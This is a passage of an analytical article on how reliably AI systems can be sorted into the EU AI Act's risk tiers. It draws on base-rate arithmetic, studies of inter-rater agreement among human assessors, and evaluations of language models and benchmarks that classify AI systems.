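| Systems that cause harm | Harm rate in the high tier | Harm rate outside it | Correct when using the tier | Correct when calling every system harmless |
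|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.04% | 85.0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 0.36% | 84.9% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 34% | 3.8% | 83.5% | 90.0% |
| 30% | 67% | 13% | 80.5% | 70.0% |

But counting correct decisions treats every mistake as equally bad. Someone who calls every system harmless makes only 100 mistakes, but each one misses a system that goes on to cause serious harm. Using the tier leads to 1,515 mistakes, 1,485 of which create unnecessary work for providers of harmless systems.

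The tier is also informative, even though more than 95% of its members are harmless. Harm is about 13 times as common inside it as outside. The ratio is almost the same when only one system in a thousand causes harm, although the positive predictive value then falls below 0.5%. A low predictive value may therefore show only that harm is rare. The same applies to forensic tools that predict uncommon crimes.

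### When the duties are worth their cost

Whether 4.5% is high enough depends on what the duties cost, how much harm they prevent and how bad the harm is. If the duties cost about the same for every system, they are worth imposing on a group of systems when:

harm rate × share of harm prevented × cost of one harm > cost of the duties for one system

If the duties prevent half of the serious harms among the systems they apply to, imposing them on the high tier prevents 35 harms across 1,555 systems, or one for every 44 systems. Imposing them on all 10,000 systems prevents one harm for every 200 systems. The duties prevent one harm for every 563 systems outside the high tier.

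Suppose preventing one serious harm is worth 100 times the cost of the duties for one system. The duties are then worth imposing on the high tier, but a regulator who had to treat all systems alike would do better to impose none. At 300 times the cost, imposing duties on every system is better than imposing none, but imposing them only on the high tier is better still. Above 563 times, the duties are worth imposing on the other systems too, and the tier no longer serves a purpose. A tier can thus be useful across a wide range of values placed on preventing a harm, even when almost all the systems in it are harmless.

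The same 4.5% would be much weaker grounds for a ban, which would deprive people of 1,485 harmless systems to stop 70 harmful ones. Testing and record-keeping need less justification because the harmless systems stay on the market. An authority that inspected only high-risk products would also miss the 30 harmful systems outside the tier.

Two of the quantities in this calculation are unknown for the EU. Nobody has measured how much harm the high-risk duties prevent, since they don't apply yet, and putting a price on a violated right is contentious. The calculation still shows what someone must believe to support the duties. For example, a critic who thinks the duties prevent only a twentieth of serious harm should want them on the high tier only if preventing one harm is worth more than 444 times their cost per system.

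### How disagreement weakens the link with harm

Researchers who want to know whether the tiers predict harm have to use the tiers that assessors actually assign, including the mistakes. Random mistakes move some harmful systems out of the high tier and some harmless ones in, which makes the tiers look less predictive. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for this effect, known as attenuation, in 1904:

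observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the tiers × reliability of the harm measure)

Reliability here means the share of a measure's variation that reflects real differences between systems. The true correlation is the one researchers would find between the tiers and the records of harm if neither contained random error.

For a tier and a yes-or-no outcome, the correlation is the phi coefficient, for which the Personality Project, a website on personality research, gives this formula in its lecture slides:

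φ = (VP − BR × SR) / √[BR × (1 − BR) × SR × (1 − SR)]

VP is the share of all systems that are both in the high tier and harmful, BR is the base rate, and SR is the share of systems in the high tier. In the example these are 0.7%, 1% and 15.55%, so φ is 0.15. This is low even though harm is 13 times as common in the high tier as outside it. A tier of this size could reach only 0.23 even if it included all 100 harmful systems, so a low correlation is poor evidence against a tier when harm is rare.

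Cohen's kappa can serve as a measure of a two-level tier's reliability if the assessors have the same error rates and make their errors independently. Suppose careful assessment would give the tier in the example, but ordinary assessors agree with a kappa of only 0.44. If the harm records are perfect, the observed correlation falls from 0.15 to 0.15 × √0.44, or about 0.10. A high tier of the same size would then contain only about 52 of the 100 harmful systems, and harm would be about six times as common inside it as outside, instead of 13 times. Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by √0.44, but the result describes error-free assessment, and the duties depend on the tiers that assessors actually assign.

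Spearman's formula holds only if the errors are random, meaning that errors in the tiers are unrelated to how harmful a system really is, beyond what its proper tier implies, and unrelated to errors in the harm records. The formula fails for the two imaginary assessors, one of whom scored only injury and the other only unfairness, because their disagreement wasn't random. It implies that their uncorrelated scores should have had no observable link with harm, yet each set predicted harm well.

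Self-interested providers can break the conditions in the other direction. The makers of 35 of the 70 harmful systems in the high tier might know that their products are dangerous and argue their way out of that tier. If everyone else classified correctly, the providers' tiers would match the correct ones for 99.65% of systems, with a kappa of 0.99, but harm would now be only three times as common in the high tier as outside it. Agreement across the whole market can be excellent even when the few disagreements are the ones that matter most, so an authority that checks providers' classifications should not pick its cases purely at random.

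Records of harm can also be skewed. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, while most other providers have no such duty. If that makes the records more complete for high-risk systems, the tier will look more predictive than it is.

### Duties that hide the tier's validity

Effective duties also distort the test, because they reduce harm only in the high tier. Gasiola and colleagues argue that assessment under the Act starts with the risk a system would pose without regulatory intervention. Once the duties apply, researchers can observe only the harm that remains.

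In the example, duties that prevent half of the serious harm in the high tier would lower its rate from 4.5% to about 2.3%, which is still about six times the rate outside the tier. Duties that prevent 92% of it would make the two rates about equal. If the tier were then abolished because it looked arbitrary, the harm would return. But the rates could also be equal because the tier was never related to harm and the duties had no effect, and incident counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

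It would help to measure harm before the duties for Annex III systems start in December 2027. Researchers could classify systems now and follow them until then, although some providers may comply early. After that date, the exempt systems that were already on the market could serve as a comparison group with the same uses but without the duties, though their age alone may make them more dangerous.

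Canada's cut-offs offer another way to estimate how the duties affect harm. A project that scores 49% of the maximum should be about as risky as one that scores 51%, but only the second must leave the final decision to a human. If harm dropped sharply just above the cut-off, the extra duties would be the likely reason. The comparison would fail if departments adjusted their answers to stay below 50%, which an unusual number of scores just under the cut-off would suggest.

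### Rare catastrophes

Counting incidents also leaves out how bad they are. The most straightforward way to combine probability and severity is expected risk, which Gasiola and colleagues define as:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of a harmful event E, s(E) is its severity, and the sum runs over all possible events.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 scheduling tools each have a 5% chance per year of causing a harm with a severity of 1, and 1,000 systems that help to run power grids each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a disaster 10,000 times as severe. The grid systems have twice the expected harm, 100 units a year against 50. But the scheduling tools would cause about 50 incidents a year, while the grid systems would have a 90% chance of causing none in ten years. Anyone who judged the tiers by incident counts alone would conclude that the grid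 systems were in too high a tier.

Ten years without a disaster would provide little evidence about the risk from these systems. As a rule of thumb, if an event has not occurred in n trials, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The ten years amount to 10,000 trials, one for each system in each year, so the annual probability could still be about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the rate assumed in the example. Weighting incidents by severity doesn't solve the problem, because the total would be zero until the first disaster and very large afterwards.

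Expected risk can make an extremely severe but improbable harm look minor. Gasiola and colleagues therefore suggest that the Act follows a "severity-first" approach, in which legislators first identify the uses whose effects would be severe and only then consider probability. For example, they read the ban on live facial recognition by the police in public places as resting only on how severely the technology affects people's rights. The exceptions to the ban do involve probability, because anyone relying on them must consider how likely harm would be without the system. Annex III lists uses with severe potential effects, and a provider can then argue under Article 6(3) that a particular system is unlikely to cause them.

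On this reading, a use can belong in the high tier even if nobody ever records an incident. But the record would also be empty if legislators had overestimated the danger, so evidence for the tier has to come from other sources, such as near misses, safety tests and the accident history of older technology in the same role.

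## Experiments in which people classify AI systems

Few researchers have asked several people to classify the same AI systems independently. Hanif, Constantino and colleagues did so in *Tough Decisions?* in 2023, when the EU AI Act was still a draft. They asked 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, 7 with a legal background and 9 without, to sort short descriptions of systems into the four levels of the Act's risk pyramid. Their longer 2024 article, *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, covers the same experiment and explains why the participants disagreed.

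### Sixteen people and eight cases

Hanif and colleagues took four cases, which they called obvious, from the draft Act: a spam filter (minimal risk), a chatbot (limited risk), a system that recognises patients' emotions (high risk) and remote biometric identification of political protesters (unacceptable risk). The other four came from publications that describe them as difficult: a device that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going, a social robot that records the behaviour of autistic children to assist their treatment, automatic transcription or enhancement of speech, and a tool that scores the risk of reoffending.

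Each participant first classified four cases using only the relevant articles and annexes. They then classified the other four with a decision tree, a chart of 20 questions whose answers lead to a tier. Hanif and colleagues rotated the cases, so eight people judged each case without the tree and the other eight with it.

| Participants | Decision tree | Correct on obvious cases | Alpha, obvious cases | Alpha, hard cases |
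|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Without | 71.4% (10 of 14) | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Legal | With | 78.6% (11 of 14) | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Non-legal | Without | 61.1% (11 of 18) | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Non-legal | With | 66.7% (12 of 18) | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| All | Without | 65.6% (21 of 32) | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| All | With | 71.9% (23 of 32) | 0.44 | 0.09 |

Every alpha is below 0.667, the lowest value Krippendorff accepts for tentative conclusions. With the tree, the non-legal participants agreed more on the obvious cases and the legal participants agreed less. Both groups agreed less on the hard cases.

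Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 71.9%, a gain of two correct judgments out of 32, one from each group. Even if all the judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change would range from a fall of 16 percentage points to a rise of 29. The alphas are also imprecise, because each comes from only four cases. With two tiers and eight judgments per case, an alpha near 0.3 based on four cases would have a margin of error of roughly 0.4 in either direction. The changes in alpha of 0.12 and 0.14 for the whole group are well within that margin.

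The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the tree. Nobody judged the same case twice, so for each case the figures with and without the tree come from different people. Two of the seven legal participants judged all four obvious cases with the tree, and a third judged all four without it. Everyone used the tree in the second half of the session, after some practice, and Hanif and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results.

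The answer key is also questionable. About half of the participants who used the tree to classify the system for recognising patients' emotions chose limited-risk, which Hanif and colleagues counted as wrong. But they also list emotion recognition among the adopted Act's main changes to the high-risk list, so "limited" may have been a defensible answer under the draft Act. Marking three or four of those answers as correct would raise accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points, which is more than the apparent effect of the tree.

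The experiment shows that people who work with AI can disagree about cases the drafters thought clear, even with the rules in front of them. It is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the rules, because participants spent only about a minute and a half on each case, and several said they had to make assumptions because the descriptions omitted the system's purpose, its output or the data it used. A provider classifying its own product would know these things.

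### Why a decision tree might lower agreement

The fall in agreement on hard cases may be due to chance, but the first question in the tree could plausibly explain it. That question was whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values. Two people who answer it differently go down different branches and may never face the same question again. One participant asked when harm becomes "significant", and several with expertise in ethics tended to classify every system as prohibited.

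The participants' reasons fit this explanation. Some called the fatigue device prohibited because they thought that a sound pushing drivers to stay on the road violated human dignity. Others thought the device helped drivers and employers, and called it high-risk. Some legal participants counted the past offenders scored by the reoffending tool as a vulnerable group, whose exploitation Article 5 forbids, while others treated the tool as ordinary high-risk support for law enforcement.

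A decision tree that asks several vague questions in a row can also compound small disagreements. If each assessor has an 80% chance of giving the more common answer to such a question, two assessors will agree on it 68% of the time. They will agree on all of three such questions only 31% of the time, although different branches can still end in the same tier. Without a tree, both might have reached the same tier by comparing the system with a familiar example.

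Any such effect would depend on the questions in the tree. Article 5 lists practices and contains no general test of whether a system harms fundamental rights, so a tree that followed the list might do better. The adopted Act would have required a new tree anyway. Hanif and colleagues note that the final text rewrote much of Annex III and added the Article 6(3) exemption, which their questions did not cover.

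### Practitioners classifying their own systems

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) used the final text of the Act, and its participants knew their systems well. The researchers built a web tool that takes the user through Articles 2, 3, 5, 6 and 50, and tested it on employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven practitioners used the tool while the researchers watched, and another 67 used a later version alone. Each brought a system from their own work. The observed group's systems included video analysis that detects fights on trains, software that estimates voltage in local power grids, and several chatbots.

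Everyone classified a different system, so the results measure how difficult people found the task but not whether two people would agree on the same system's tier. Schnitzer and colleagues also do not report how many of the 78 reached the right tier, although they saw several misclassifications in the sessions they observed.

Participants had particular trouble with the term "safety component". The AI Act defined it differently from EU machinery law, so an engineer who knew the machinery definition could misapply it without noticing. Participants also struggled to decide whether their product was an "AI system" and what counted as direct interaction with a person or as synthetic content. When answering the question on prohibited practices, several considered how someone might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use.

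The question about product law was also hard, because to answer it a practitioner must know whether any of 20 EU laws covers the product and whether that law requires an outside body to assess it. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and 9 of those 21 named this one. These figures probably understate the problem, because someone who confidently applies the wrong definition would not report difficulty.

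Participants opened the definitions and worked examples more than any other help, and found links to the legal text the least useful. Only 6 of the 67 clicked on an expert's contact details, yet in the questionnaire participants rated the availability of an expert highest. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that participants found an expert very helpful when they needed one, and otherwise tended to give neutral or negative answers. They conclude that access to experts would benefit practitioners most. In the observed group, only half of those who answered the follow-up questionnaire felt confident classifying a system with the tool alone.

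Some of these problems may have eased since then. The participants did the task before the Commission published its guidelines on the definition of an AI system in February 2025, and before the 2026 amendments clarified "safety component". Neither change specifies which product laws require an outside assessment.

### Newer tests with shared documents

The most recent test in which several people classified the same AI systems covered only two systems. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) evaluates software that reads a project's documentation, assigns a risk level under the amended EU AI Act and drafts requirements for the developers. As part of the evaluation, five academics who had published on AI ethics judged the risk level themselves.

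All five experts classified a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs as high-risk. The other system outlines organs in medical scans and also predicts facts about the patient's body, which the software had treated as biometric categorisation. Three experts classified it as high-risk, one as prohibited, and one could not tell. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had chosen this system because its classification was contestable, so the split does not show how often experts disagree in general. The experts' answers may also not have been fully independent of the software's, because the same workbook asked them to rate requirements from Articles 9 to 15. Those articles apply only to high-risk systems, so the experts could have guessed the level the software had assigned.

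The experts also checked 15 facts that the software had extracted about the two systems. They accepted the facts in 62 of 72 answers (86%), but alpha was −0.03, again because of the prevalence effect, since most answers were "yes".

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) was a larger study that used shared documents but asked a different legal question. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. After a training session, three people with legal training read each excerpt and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely the system was to comply with a given article of the Act. Alpha for their ratings was 0.651, just under the threshold for tentative conclusions.

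Much of the disagreement came from two of the six annotators, one consistently stricter than the others and one more lenient. Without those two, alpha would have been 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept them in the main analysis to avoid choosing their data after seeing the results. Real authorities will also have strict and lenient officials, so the lower alpha from all six annotators is probably the better guide to practice. Every system in the study was high-risk by design, so the study provides no direct evidence about agreement on tiers.

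### Agreement on related tasks

Other studies have measured agreement on skills that classification requires, such as judging technical evidence against a rubric and sorting legal provisions into categories.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) tested a rubric for scoring how well AI projects protect themselves against attack. The rubric has four levels for each security control and specifies which files count as evidence. Two assessors independently scored 15 controls on each of two open-source projects. They gave the same score in 60% of the 30 comparisons and differed by more than one level in only one comparison.

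Weighted kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights. Without weights, the published scores give a kappa of 0.41. The assessors' scores matched in 11 of 15 cases for one project and 7 of 15 for the other. They disagreed mostly when a document described a security practice but no file showed that the project enforced it. An assessor under the AI Act would face a similar problem when a provider's brochure and technical file give different impressions of a product.

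Raters have agreed somewhat more when sorting the Act's text into categories, after a lot of preparation. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, had four raters sort 87 requirements for high-risk systems by whether each mainly concerned an AI-specific risk, a process or documentation. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.69. For individual pairs of raters and single categories, kappa ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. Agreement was lowest on whether a requirement addressed an AI-specific risk, which required the most technical judgment.

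These figures are probably higher than a regulator could expect. The raters worked at the same institution and had similar backgrounds. They had practised on 21 of the 87 requirements, revising the instructions until their agreement passed a set threshold, and those 21 were also in the final set. The researchers warn that agreement within such a group shows that people can apply the instructions consistently, but not that they apply them correctly.

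In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024), eight law students annotated 200 provisions of EU law after more than ten rounds of training. For the tasks with three annotators, agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.25 for clauses that give someone a legal power to 0.79 for clauses that set a law's scope. It was 0.49 for prohibitions and about 0.61 for exceptions, both of which matter when classifying an AI system. Some of the low values are partly due to how rarely a type of clause appeared. In the task on powers, for instance, the students agreed on 89% of the passages, but few passages contained a power.

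The researchers then told the students where they had disagreed, without showing them each other's answers, and let them revise their work. Alpha rose to 0.71 for prohibitions but reached only 0.35 for powers. One of the researchers then reviewed the remaining conflicts and corrected what looked like mistakes. Agreement became nearly perfect in many categories, but the researchers concluded that the reviewer had probably imposed a personal reading of the instructions. If an authority corrected every file before measuring agreement, the result would likewise mostly reflect the corrector's views.

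The article also cites a 2023 review by Braun of 29 publications that used annotated legal texts, in which the average alpha was 0.677 and the highest was 0.78. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) reports similar agreement, a kappa of 0.65, among annotators who judged whether whole court decisions were formalistic. Trained people who apply legal categories under research conditions thus often reach agreement scores between 0.6 and 0.8. Untrained providers would probably not do better on the AI Act's tiers, though clear-cut products could make their task easier.

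### The missing study

No one appears to have published an experiment in which independent assessors classify AI systems from the same full case files under the final Act and guidelines. One reason is that the European Commission has so far issued only a draft of the guidelines. Researchers could prepare such a study now and run it when the final version comes out.

Each file should contain everything the Commission would use to determine the intended purpose, including the sales materials, and the provider's reasoning if it claims the Article 6(3) exemption. Assessors would work alone and have no stake in the result. They should record a separate answer for each step (prohibited practices, the product route, the Annex III use, the exemption and the transparency duties), so that researchers can see where two assessors disagreed. Separate answers would also keep assessors from appearing to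 disagree about a chatbot that is both high-risk and subject to transparency duties.

The number of cases depends on how precise the result must be. For two assessors and a yes-or-no question, such as whether a system is high-risk, a rough formula is:

standard error of kappa ≈ √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of cases] / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that half of the systems are high-risk and the true kappa is 0.6. Observed agreement is then 0.80 and chance agreement is 0.50. To estimate kappa to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, researchers would need 246 cases. If only a tenth of the systems were high-risk, they would need more than 700. They would need fewer if they included extra high-risk systems in the test set, reported agreement on each tier separately, and then reweighted the cases to match an ordinary mix of products.

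Using more assessors per case would reduce the number of files needed, by an amount that depends on how disagreement is spread across the cases. The table assumes that the probability of a high-risk rating varies between cases according to a beta distribution, a common model for this kind of data.

| Assessors per case | Cases needed | Total readings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 246 | 492 |
| 5 | 95 | 475 |
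| 10 | 70 | 700 |

Five assessors per case seems sensible, because it cuts the number of files by more than half without adding readings. But the same five people should not read every file, because the results would then describe only them. The strict and lenient annotators in the compliance study show how much a few individuals can affect the results. The standard error of an estimate of how much strictness varies between assessors is about 32% of the estimate with six assessors and about 11% with 40. Neither figure includes the added error from each assessor reading a limited number of files.

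A workable design would therefore have 40 assessors each read 12 of 96 case files, so that every file gets five readings. At two hours per reading, this would take 960 hours, a little over half a year's work for one person. The assessors should include staff from providers and authorities as well as independent lawyers. Estimating agreement within each group with the same precision, however, would require each group to read about 95 cases, with five readings per case.

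Testing whether a decision tree or new guidance improves agreement would take far more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement of 0.12, the change that Hanif and colleagues saw on their four obvious cases, researchers would need about 270 cases with five readings each in both conditions. They could use fewer cases if different assessors read the same ones with and without the tree or guidance.

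Getting documentation for real AI systems may be harder than recruiting assessors. Marino and colleagues used fictional documents because providers publish little or no technical documentation of the kind the Act requires. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues found that only 10 of 128 public code repositories met their criteria, which included stating the facts that determine the risk level. They later dropped one of their three chosen systems because journalists, not the provider, had written its documentation. Researchers would probably need confidential files from providers or market surveillance authorities. If providers volunteered only their clearest cases, the results would overstate agreement across the market.

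## Large classification exercises by expert teams and language models

Several organisations have classified large numbers of AI systems to estimate how many would be high-risk under the EU AI Act. Most of these exercises produced one agreed tier per system, so they provide little direct evidence about reliability. But they show how much the results depend on choices the law leaves to the assessor.

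### Estimates of the high-risk share

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The share mattered because compliance is expensive. A study for the same assessment put the first-year cost of one high-risk product at €216,000 to €319,000 for a company with 50 employees (quoted in appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*). In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the policy analyst Ben Mueller, whose own cost figure the Commission disputed, said that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, questioned an assumed share of 10% because the draft defined high-risk systems so broadly, and he asked for a substitute assessment.

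Three later studies classified systems or companies one by one. Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, worked with experts in law and computer science to classify German AI products and projects. They found that the draft Act would regulate about 30% of them. The high-risk share may be smaller, since the draft also imposed transparency duties on some other systems. appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) classified 106 business systems. The appliedAI Institute, a related non-profit, published its much larger study of German startups in 2026.

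| Estimate | What it counts | Version of the law | High-risk share | Unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (2021) | All AI applications | Its own proposal | 5–15% | Not given |
| Hauer and colleagues (2023) | Products and projects on a German platform | April 2021 draft | About 30% "regulated" | Number not given |
| appliedAI (2023) | 106 systems for general business functions | Drafts of 2021 and 2022 | 18% | 40%, kept in the total |
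| appliedAI Institute (2026) | 559 startups, by riskiest use | Final Act, without the Article 6(3) exemption | 25.4% | 69 startups, left out of the total |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of sample could account for the whole spread. appliedAI took its examples from a public library covering ten business functions, with 8 to 14 systems for each. Nine of the 10 human resources systems were high-risk, compared with 10 of the other 96. Without the human resources systems, the high-risk share would have been about 10%, in the middle of the Commission's range. If they had made up a quarter of the library, the share would have been about 30%.

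The share of high-risk uses was even higher in two other lists, each containing 138 computer-generated uses. It was 58% in *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), which covered mobile and wearable devices, and 48% in *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025). Neither list reflects how common each use is. Hauer and colleagues also warn that their database is unrepresentative, and none of these studies drew a random sample of the AI systems on the EU market.

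How a study treats unclear cases matters almost as much. appliedAI could not settle the tier of 42 systems but kept them in the total, so its high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The appliedAI Institute left out its 69 unclear startups. If both studies count unclear cases in the total, the high-risk share is 17.9% for appliedAI and 22.6% for the Institute. If both leave them out, appliedAI has the higher share, at 29.7% compared with 25.4%.

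Many of appliedAI's unclear cases were unclear because of the draft's wording. For example, banks must by law look for signs of money laundering, and appliedAI could not tell whether they do so "on behalf of" the authorities, which could put their software under the law enforcement heading. Nor could it tell whether software that predicts when a machine needs repair can be a safety component if it is not part of the machine. EU officials suggested that most of the unclear cases would fall in the lower tier, while appliedAI expected companies in doubt to choose the higher one. If both were right, the share of systems classified as high-risk would depend on who classified them.

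The 2026 study also counts companies, whereas the Commission counted applications. It treats a startup as high-risk if any of its uses is high-risk, and the 628 startups had 2,451 uses, or about four each. If every startup had four uses, and each use independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of startups would have at least one high-risk use. A startup's uses tend to resemble each other, so the true share of uses that are high-risk is probably above 7%, but it could easily lie within the Commission's range. The study does not report this share, so it does not establish the appliedAI Institute's conclusion that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German AI startups.

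Nobody has applied two versions of the law to the same systems, so the effect of the changes is unknown. The appliedAI Institute did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption, for lack of guidance, so some of the startups it classified as high-risk may be able to claim it. The institute also expected the 2026 amendments to change only the deadlines, but they narrowed the definition of a safety component as well, which could take a few more startups out of the high-risk tier.

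### Five models and two reviewers

In the 2026 study, an OpenAI model searched the web for each startup's products and described each use of AI, including its purpose, sector, level of autonomy and effect on individuals. Five language models from different companies then assigned a tier to each use: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Mistral Large. They followed a long prompt in which the institute's lawyers and AI experts had set out the Act's rules. All five models are now well behind the best available.

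Each model chose one of seven labels, and the most common label became the final classification. Ties went to the lower tier. Three of the seven labels were kinds of high risk (under Annex I, under Annex III, and high risk with transparency duties), so the high-risk vote could split. If three models each chose a different high-risk label and the other two chose "low-risk", the use would be classified as low-risk even though most of the models considered it high-risk.

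Two experienced reviewers then checked the output. If both accepted the models' label, it became final. Otherwise they discussed the case and chose the label they found most reasonable. The study describes this in one place as a review of every classification and in another as a review of "600-plus use cases", which is close to the number of startups and far below 2,451. If the reviewers saw only the use that the models rated riskiest at each startup, they could not have caught a high-risk use that the models ranked lower.

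The reviewers could not classify 69 startups from public information. One sells software that analyses lithium-ion batteries, and this software might be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure or in a regulated product. Another tracks human movement on video for sports clubs and clinics, and its public description does not make clear whether it can also identify people. The appliedAI Institute had the same difficulty with staff-scheduling tools, whose tier depends on the data they use. A provider would know most of these facts, so an 11% rate of unclear cases probably overstates how hard it is for providers to classify their own products.

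### What the 89.6% accuracy figure measures

The appliedAI Institute reports that its five-model panel was 89.6% accurate, which it calculated by comparing the models' label for each of the 559 startups with the final label.

| Models' label | Final label: high-risk | Final label: transparency duties | Final label: low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 6 | 49 | 197 |
| Transparency duties | 0 | 140 | 2 | 142 |
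| Low-risk | 0 | 1 | 219 | 220 |

The two sets of labels match for 501 startups, which gives a kappa of 0.84. This is far higher than any agreement reported between people classifying AI systems independently. But the reviewers saw the models' label and reasoning before they decided, and they had to discuss a case only if one of them objected. The kappa therefore reflects how often reviewers accepted a proposed tier, not how often they would have reached the same tier alone. The study also does not report agreement between the two reviewers.

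The reviewers rejected 55 of the 197 high-risk labels (28%). Of the 58 labels they changed, 57 moved to a category with fewer duties, and they raised no startups to high-risk.

The institute attributes this to the models leaning towards caution. Reviewers may instead look harder at high-risk labels, because the model's reasoning points to a provision that they can check, while a low-risk label gives them less to dispute. If just 5% of the 362 startups that the models had not labelled high-risk were in fact high-risk and the reviewers missed them, there would be 18 more high-risk startups. The high-risk share would be 28.6%, and the models would have missed 11% of the high-risk startups instead of none.

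A small blind check could test this. If 5% of those 362 startups really were high-risk, a lawyer who classified about 60 of them at random, without seeing the models' labels, would have a 95% chance of including at least one high-risk startup. Measuring the effect of the proposed label itself would take more work. Researchers could show reviewers the label for a random half of the cases. If reviewers called 30% of startups high-risk without a label and 20% when shown a "low-risk" label, the experiment would need about 290 startups in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each half would then be about as large as the institute's whole sample.

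The models might be less accurate on new startups, because the team revised its prompt during development when the models got a type of use mostly wrong. The accuracy figure also leaves out the 69 unclear cases. With those included, accuracy would be 80% if the models assigned a definite tier to all of them, and 91% if the models labelled them all "uncertain".

The study's stated purpose was exploratory, and the reviewers' corrections make its estimate of the high-risk share more credible than the models' 35%. But the 89.6% is a very poor measure of how reliably people or models can assign tiers.

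### Benchmarks of language models

A benchmark compares a model's answers with reference labels, so its value depends on where the labels come from. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to generate 339 fictional scenarios covering the Act's four risk tiers. They turned their own reading of the law into flowcharts, then used these to write a separate prompt for each tier. Each scenario's reference label is the tier whose prompt was used to generate it. They say that legal experts still need to validate the results.

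They then tested mistral-small3.2, a fairly small model that could look up articles of the Act. In the table, precision is the share of scenarios the model placed in a tier that have that tier as their reference label. Recall is the share of scenarios with that reference label that the model placed in the tier. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Tier | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
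|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited-risk | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal-risk | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The model correctly classified only 29% of the minimal-risk scenarios, and the other figures imply that it classified most of the rest as limited-risk. The benchmark may be partly at fault. Davvetas and colleagues based the limited-risk tier partly on Article 10, which covers data governance and applies only to high-risk systems. They also asked the model about privacy concerns and potential misuse, although neither determines whether a system has transparency duties.

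The F1 of 0.85 for the high tier probably overstates how accurately ordinary products would be classified. A scenario written to fit a tier will usually contain clear signs of that tier, whereas a startup's website may omit the fact that decides its tier. Some of the scenarios were borderline, however. Davvetas and colleagues mention a system that manipulates social media content to influence voters, which could count as either high-risk or prohibited.

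People supplied the labels in two earlier tests. Two of the researchers behind *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* classified all 138 uses and found that a language model had got 15% wrong. A compliance expert reviewed those disputed uses and agreed with the researchers, but did not check the other 85%, where the researchers and the model could have made the same mistake. In *Atlas of AI Risks*, a model and human experts agreed on 90% of uses. In all 14 disagreements, the model chose low-risk, the tier with the fewest duties, while the experts thought the use was impossible to classify without more information. A model that guesses when facts are missing will look more decisive than a careful person.

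### Results with newer models

Most evidence on newer models comes from questions about the law. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight AI assistants on 110 questions with answers that experts had written or reviewed. OpenAI's gpt-5.5, with a basic tool for looking up passages, got about 89% fully right. Only two of the five assistants built for the purpose by companies and a university scored better overall than the general-purpose ones. Another model graded the answers, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 grades in a sample.

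Two of the questions that the assistants failed most often concern the high-risk tier. One asks whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The reference answer is a clear no, but the assistants tended to reply "not necessarily" and were marked wrong in 45 of 48 gradings. Virgolin and colleagues concede that the failures may partly reflect the annotator's preference. The assistants' answer is arguably more accurate legally, because the exemption for such systems has conditions and never covers one that profiles people. The reference answer may therefore need correcting.

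Another question asks for all the Act's risk categories. Under the answer key, an answer that mentions "limited risk" must add that the law does not define the term. The assistants failed 33 of 48 gradings on this question. The risk pyramid, which includes a "limited risk" tier, is so common in writing about the Act that models trained on such text may well repeat it. Several models could then agree on a tier that does not exist in law.

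Tests of current models on real systems are still very small. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tried their software on two systems. It used gpt-6-astra to extract facts from each system's documentation, and a fixed script then derived the risk tier from those facts. Of the 44 facts that the script could use, 38 were missing for one system and 39 for the other. One of the systems was a medical imaging tool. Two experts commented that its documentation alone did not support the rule that had decided its tier, although one of them agreed with the script that the tool was high-risk.

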